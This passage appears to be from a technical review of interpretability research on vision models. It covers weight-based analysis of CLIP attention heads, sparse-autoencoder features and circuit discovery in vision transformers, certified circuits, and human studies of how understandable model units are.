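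Each of the two studies looked at only one kind of unit in one kind of network, so they can't show whether the convolutional CLIP stores concepts in channels and the transformer in attention heads. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) examines channels and heads together in the convolutional CLIP. This network ends in a single attention layer that pools the last feature maps, so its output can be split by attention head and image position, and then further by channel. The paper argues that there are too few attention heads for all the concepts CLIP has learned, so each has to cover several, and that pairs of one channel and one head are easier to interpret. The same kind of decomposition therefore works on both architectures, though it transfers less easily to transformers with other kinds of attention, such as attention within windows.

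### Reading attention heads from their weights

Attention weights change with the image, but each head's value and output matrices are fixed. Together they form one matrix, $W_{VO}$, which determines what the head transfers from the tokens it attends to. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) interprets CLIP's attention heads from this matrix alone, without running any images through the network.

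They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part has an input direction $u_k$, an output direction $v_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$. For a token $x_j$, the head's output at position $i$ is then

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_k \sigma_k \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j \cdot u_k)\Big)\, v_k$$

Suppose direction $v_k$ has strength 2, and two patches match its input direction with values of 3 and 0. With attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the head adds 2·(0.25·3 + 0.75·0) = 1.5 times $v_k$. If the attention weights swap, it adds 4.5 times $v_k$. Only the amount depends on the image, so the direction can be labelled once.

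The labels come from CLIP's own text network. A direction for red apples might match "red" and "apple" about equally well, but neither word alone would fully describe it, so the method builds a short weighted list of concepts. It repeatedly adds the concept that best explains the part of the direction not yet covered, with a bonus for concepts similar to those already chosen. In one of the last layers of a large OpenCLIP model, the method gave one head's strongest direction a list of winter scenes. It gave another head's strongest direction "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that this direction represents pairs.

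The bonus for similar concepts makes the lists look coherent whether or not the directions are. Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate the lists' coherence, but a high rating is partly a result of the bonus. Two other checks are more informative. The team replaced the directions in the last layer with reconstructions from their lists, and accuracy hardly fell. They also deleted directions whose lists described backgrounds and tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds on the wrong background, such as a seabird in a forest. The last column gives accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

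| OpenCLIP model | All images | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions deleted | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads deleted, using the method of Gandelsman and colleagues | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions deleted | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random deletions show that not every cut of this size helps, so the labels evidently identify directions that carry background information. Deleting these directions beat deleting whole heads by only 0.9 and 2.6 points. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task had a smaller effect, raising accuracy by at most 1 point on three datasets. Suppressing directions for nudity and violence barely changed how often an unsafe text query retrieved a safe image (29.3% before, 29.5% after).

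Gentile and colleagues also compared weights before and after fine-tuning on flowers, pets or birds. The directions hardly moved, and most of the small changes matched the new subject. But their analysis covers only the fixed part of attention in the last four layers. They leave the MLPs to future work, along with the query and key matrices that determine which patches a head draws on.

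## Learned features and circuits in vision transformers

Analysing attention heads leaves out a vision transformer's MLPs. To cover more of the network, researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit discovery, two methods from work on language models. Circuit discovery removes parts of a network, or replaces their outputs, to find which parts a task depends on.

Interpretability methods for language models transfer to ViTs because the two have nearly the same structure, with attention heads and MLPs that add their outputs to a residual stream. Some of the ideas behind these methods came from vision research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from the Distill articles on InceptionV1 to circuits in language models, and then to SAEs, which by mid-2024 could extract features from models with billions of weights.

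Images are somewhat harder to work with than text in interpretability research. A ViT processes hundreds of patch tokens, more than the short sentences used in many studies of language models. Removing a zebra from a photograph is also harder than swapping one name for another in a sentence.

### Whether ViT neurons have more meanings

One argument for using SAEs on ViTs is that ViT neurons are more polysemantic than convolutional channels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this claim in the introduction to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, but they didn't test it on a convolutional network. Two of the three works they cite for it are about language models and small artificial networks.

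ReLU may help align a convolutional network's channels with concepts, but no activation function acts directly on a ViT's residual stream. In theory, training is therefore less likely to align features there with single neurons.

Direct comparisons of units in ViTs and convolutional networks are scarce. *VisionLogic* (2025) reports that, in its examples, a ViT used more units per visual concept than a ResNet, whose units were sparser and more distinct. This doesn't establish that the ViT's units were more polysemantic, meaning that each responded to more concepts. Ten neurons that respond only to beaks would spread one concept over ten units, but none would be polysemantic.

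Some convolutional channels also appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept, so they aren't a clean baseline. For each of the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer of a 50-layer ResNet, *PURE* (2024) split the images that activated the neuron most into two groups. For a few hundred neurons, the images within each group were much more alike than those in the full set, which suggests that these neurons respond to two separate concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found that channels in a later group of layers were significantly more polysemantic than those in the group before it, so a fair comparison of architectures would have to match layers by depth.

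Neurons in ViTs and convolutional networks seem to detect similar things. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled neurons in several ViTs and a 50-layer ResNet and found colour detectors in the early layers of both and object detectors in the late ones. The ResNet had more texture detectors, and the ViTs had more detectors for objects and natural elements in their middle layers. So the claim that ViT neurons are more polysemantic is plausible but weakly supported.

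### 6,600 features labelled by hand

Most earlier studies of SAE features in ViTs covered only late layers. Kim and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer of three transformers: a ViT trained on labels, CLIP and DINOv2. They limited the number of active features by setting all but the $k$ largest activations to zero, rather than using a penalty as Gorton did. They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

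Raters judged whether they could interpret each of 640 visualisations per layer, without knowing which showed SAE features and which showed raw neurons. The SAE features scored higher in every layer, both with the team's own raters and with 16 people from outside the field. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features represented things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

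The team then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. As in convolutional networks, early features respond to colours and lines, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. This fits Gruver and colleagues' finding that cutting the image into patches is the largest single source of translation error in ViTs. By the sixth layer, a feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

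The second layer contains curve detectors that together cover all orientations, like the family in InceptionV1. Other early features respond to a particular row, column or patch whatever the picture shows. A ViT can form these features easily from its position embeddings, while a convolutional network has to derive position from the padding at the border.

### Tracing a decision through the features

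A list of features doesn't explain a decision. For language models, *Circuit Tracing* describes a "replacement model", which swaps a network's MLPs for more interpretable components that imitate them. Kim and colleagues replace the residual stream instead. Their model is a graph in which each node is an SAE feature and each edge links features in neighbouring layers. The importance of the edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

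$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u - u_0)$$

where $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u_0$ is the median activation of $u$. Suppose a feature for green has an activation of 3 and a median of 1. If each unit of green adds 0.5 to a feature for apples, and each unit of that adds 2 to the score, the edge has an importance of 2·0.5·(3 − 1) = 2. Starting at the last layer, the method keeps the $k$ most important features and then works backwards, keeping those with the strongest edges to features it has already chosen.

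The team tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. A faithfulness of 0% means a circuit does no better than an empty one, and 100% means it reproduces the full class score. The figures are averages over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons, best method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
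| SAE features, simplest method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| SAE features, best method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Much of the gain comes from a correction for noisy gradients, which raised the ViT's score from 74.2% to 94.1%. The features also matter, since circuits of neurons reached only 61.4% with the same correction.

In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate the early layers, round shapes appear at layer 6, round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9. Another circuit builds a curve detector from colour contrasts, lines and smaller curves, much as InceptionV1 does. This is better evidence for universality than matching features alone, because the steps that build the detector also match, but it is only one example.

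Kim and colleagues also used the circuits to correct a bias. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph included a graffiti feature. They removed such features for seven classes and measured how often a picture of the real object scored higher than a picture with only the misleading cue. That rate rose from 85.4% to 90.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 points. SpuFix, a method that examines all of a class's training images, reached 91.7%.

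The graph is readable partly because it leaves a lot out. It averages each feature over all patches, so it can't distinguish wheels below a window from wheels above one, a distinction InceptionV1's car detector makes. It also omits the attention heads and MLPs, so it shows that round shapes and green lead to an apple feature but not which components combine them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation.

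### Automatic circuits of neurons

Other researchers start from the network's components. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) automated the search that the Circuits team did by hand. They show a network pictures of one concept and score every pair of channels in successive layers by multiplying the earlier channel's activation by its influence on the later one. The method keeps a few channels per layer and revises the selection until it stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars, it recovered all four channels in the manually identified car circuit of InceptionV1, along with others that also respond to cars.

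To test whether such circuits matter, the team retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combine two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer. When they blocked the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer. The intervention had removed the sports car concept and left the loafer concept in place. Blocking channels chosen by the size of their weights had a negligible effect, as did blocking random channels, so large weights alone may not be enough to identify a circuit.

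The team also used the method to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. Their test pictures showed a red or green traffic light with text naming the other colour. CLIP classified 3% of these correctly, and 87% after the team removed a text circuit that contained 6% of the edges in one layer.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) refined this approach by finding several circuits for one image, each for a different concept. These methods find neurons that work together, but they assign whole neurons to circuits, so removing a neuron shared by two circuits damages both.

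### Testing a single connection

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for circuits made of connections. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts one that Arthur Conmy and colleagues developed for language models in 2023. It treats a ViT as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the input to a later component $v$ is a sum of separate contributions, and the method can change one of them without touching the others:

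$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is component $u$'s contribution for the original photograph, and $r_u(\tilde x)$ is its contribution for a copy in which a program has replaced the object with a plausible background. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise.

One method for finding a circuit in a vision transformer goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one that barely affects the score for "zebra" when switched off. Switching off a connection means replacing its value with the value it has when the zebra is gone from the picture. Suppose an MLP receives 5 from head A and 1 from head B when the zebra is present, and 1 from each when it is gone. Switching off A's connection changes the MLP's input from 6 to 2, but switching off B's changes nothing, so the method removes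 B's connection.

Replacing an output with the one from a picture without the zebra is a gentler test than setting it to zero, a value that later layers may never normally receive. In the title of their paper at the 2026 CVPR workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado say that zeroing overstates how much DINO transformers depend on the content of their registers.

To keep the search manageable, Żukowska and colleagues treat all the heads in a layer as one receiver but each head as a separate sender. By a simple count, this leaves about 2,000 connections in a ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads. On a ViT-Base, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections (at most about 200) classified the target class almost perfectly. The strongest competing method needed roughly ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

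These circuits are less self-sufficient than the figure suggests. The other 90% of connections still transmit activations from the same picture with the zebra removed, including the savannah. The circuit therefore contains what the zebra adds to the scene, but not any reliance on the savannah. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to keep background effects out. They also measure accuracy only on pictures of the target class, so they don't test whether the circuit would misclassify a horse as a zebra.

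Related classes have similar circuits. The circuit for Pembroke corgis shares many more connections with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers. But when the team repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, the overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was only 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of equal size, 75% to 89% of each one's connections would appear in the other. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the network has several routes to the same answer. The search's results may also depend on which photographs it uses, and the overlap alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

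The Vi-CD paper presents its method as the first to discover circuits on the computation graph of a vision transformer. That claim is fair for connections between attention heads and MLPs, but earlier work in vision had also built graphs with weighted edges. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) linked concepts across layers, and Kim and colleagues linked SAE features in ViTs.

### Steering with a circuit

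Żukowska and colleagues also searched for the circuits behind typographic attacks, using pairs of pictures with and without added text. For each component in such a circuit, they calculated how much the text changed its output on average. When the model ran on new pictures, they subtracted the direction of this average change wherever it appeared. The table gives results for OpenCLIP, averaged over the attack words.

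| Added text | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Bezel-style | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Accuracy on the attacked images rose from about 35% to between 45% and 50%, so the model usually stopped giving the attacker's answer but didn't always give the correct one. The bezel defence also lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 points, which is a large drop. Intervening on random circuits of the same size didn't produce this pattern, so the location of the intervention matters.

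A second test used searches with words about danger added to the captions. Steering the model with circuits for rifles and revolvers reduced its retrieval rate for manipulated items from 11.7% to about 5%, and ordinary search results stayed about as good.

### Circuits that survive a change of photographs

If a circuit depends on which photographs the researcher happened to use, it may describe the sample more than the network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a guarantee against this. They run an existing discovery method 1,000 times, deleting each photograph with probability $p$ before every run. A component enters the certified circuit only if it turns up in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, the decision on any such component then stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

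$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

photographs. The default settings for images are $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which give log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one photograph. Covering five would mean deleting about 89% of the photographs in each run, which works only with a large collection. The guarantee is sound but, at the default, quite small.

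The experiments cover ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and the language model GPT-2 Small. The main image results are for the ResNets, and the ViT-B/16 results are in an appendix. The image circuits consist of channels or neurons, and only the GPT-2 circuits consist of connections, so the paper doesn't certify the connection-based circuits that Vi-CD finds in ViTs.

| ResNet-101 | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
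|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Share of channels kept, ImageNet | 100% | 70% | 34% |

Anani and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that certification removes misleading components. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to dials and watch faces, while the rejected ones often responded to hands and wrists. But if the full network uses wrists as evidence for watches, a faithful explanation should include them. A circuit with 94% accuracy on photographs where the network's own accuracy is 7% isn't reproducing what the network does. Each circuit is also tested only on its own class, so one that always answered "crocodile" would score perfectly on crocodiles. The stability results don't have this problem. After certification, circuits found again on other kinds of photographs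 overlapped more with the originals, except on ImageNet-O, where results varied widely.

### Whether people understand the units

A faithful and stable circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its parts respond to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could do this for 80 units from each of nine models. Participants saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then picked which of two new images also activated it strongly. Larger models, larger datasets, newer architectures and newer training methods did not make the units easier to understand. The test examines units one at a time, so a model with clear features spread over many neurons would do badly.

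In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another problem when they repeated the test for two of the models. They replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a ViT-B/32, presumably by ruling out whichever image resembled the least activating ones.

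In the original study, the ResNet scored 83% and the ViT 80%. The ResNet's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the ViT's is about 27 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. This conclusion depends on how one corrects for guessing. The ResNet could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and the ViT 46, so each achieved about 57% of its possible gain. The safest reading is that this test shows no clear difference between the two architectures.

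For their main study, Colin and colleagues used SAE features instead of neurons and designed new tasks. They compared six ViTs: two trained on labels and four foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks). For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they chose the three features that mattered most to a classifier built on the model. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs that activated the feature and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

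| Model | Training | Click score (chance = 50) | Fit of descriptions (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

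All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size, on all three measures. The gap was large for SigLIP and DINOv2 and moderate for the other two. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately, so people may misunderstand a feature that seems clear to them.

The photographs, the SAEs' training data and the classifier that selected the features all came from ImageNet, which may have helped the models trained on labels. A DINOv2 feature for depth or texture might be clear but still rarely rank among the top three for naming an object.

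The title's claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated is also stronger than the data support. The correlations between ImageNet accuracy and the three scores were −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48, and those for segmentation went as low as −0.77. None was statistically significant, but with only six models, the results are equally consistent with a moderate trade-off. The best predictor of the click score was how tightly a feature's activation concentrates in one part of the image (a correlation of 0.91). DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2. This is a promising lead for training more interpretable models, but the click scores may be higher partly because compact targets are easier to click on.

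Since all six models are transformers, the main study can't settle whether convolutional networks have clearer features.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Two of the studies above depend on SAEs, which have well-known faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and general features that split into narrower ones. Colin and colleagues measured the two problems that matter most for ViTs, which are that an SAE doesn't reproduce the activations exactly and that retraining it gives different features.

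| Model | Variance reconstructed | Features found again by a second SAE | Click score, all features | Click score, repeated features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 71% | 65% | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B | 72% | 80% | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| CLIP | 73% | 50% | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| DINOv3 | 82% | 51% | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| SigLIP | 90% | 77% | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| DINOv2 | 80% | 84% | 71.0 | 69.8 |

The reconstructions miss between 10% and 29% of the variance, so participants never saw whatever the models encode there. Colin and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the ranking. ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same reconstruction quality but differ by 5.7 points on the click score, and SigLIP has the best reconstruction with one of the lowest scores. Their argument about the ranking is good, though it doesn't show that the missing variance is unimportant. Kim and colleagues instead give the reconstruction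 error its own node in the graph. This keeps the arithmetic right, but it can leave the circuit with a node that nobody can interpret, as in one of their circuits for position.

Instability is the more serious objection, because half of CLIP's features had no counterpart in a second SAE that differed only in its random start. This was true even under a lenient criterion, which counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, an angle of up to 60 degrees. Restricting the study to features that recurred in a second SAE changed the scores by at most 3.3 points and left both label-trained models on top, so the comparison between models still holds. Instability matters more for claims about a particular feature. For example, it would be worth checking that a second SAE also finds a graffiti detector before concluding that a ViT has one.

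*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) keeps most of the network's own channels and splits only the polysemantic ones, dividing each into several that respond to one concept. This avoids learning a whole new dictionary, but it can't find a feature spread thinly over many channels, like the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1. Vi-CD also needs no dictionary, but its circuits show only which heads and MLPs exchange information, not what the information means.

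### Comparing models in place of methods

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that researchers have spent more than a decade building and comparing interpretability methods but have hardly asked whether models are becoming easier to understand. They want researchers to use the existing tools to compare what different models represent and compute. They also want researchers to test whether the people who rely on a model can understand it, and they stress that the people tested should be independent evaluators, not experts who already know what they expect to see.

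The complaint seems fair, given how few studies compare models. The view that the tools are mature enough is harder to accept, because the ranking of a ResNet and a ViT changed with the correction for guessing, and half of CLIP's features changed with the SAE's random start. Comparing models will therefore also require more work on methods. The choice of participants matters too. The 377 people in the ViT study were paid online volunteers looking at everyday photographs, but a hospital would need to know whether a radiologist can tell what a feature in a chest X-ray stands for.
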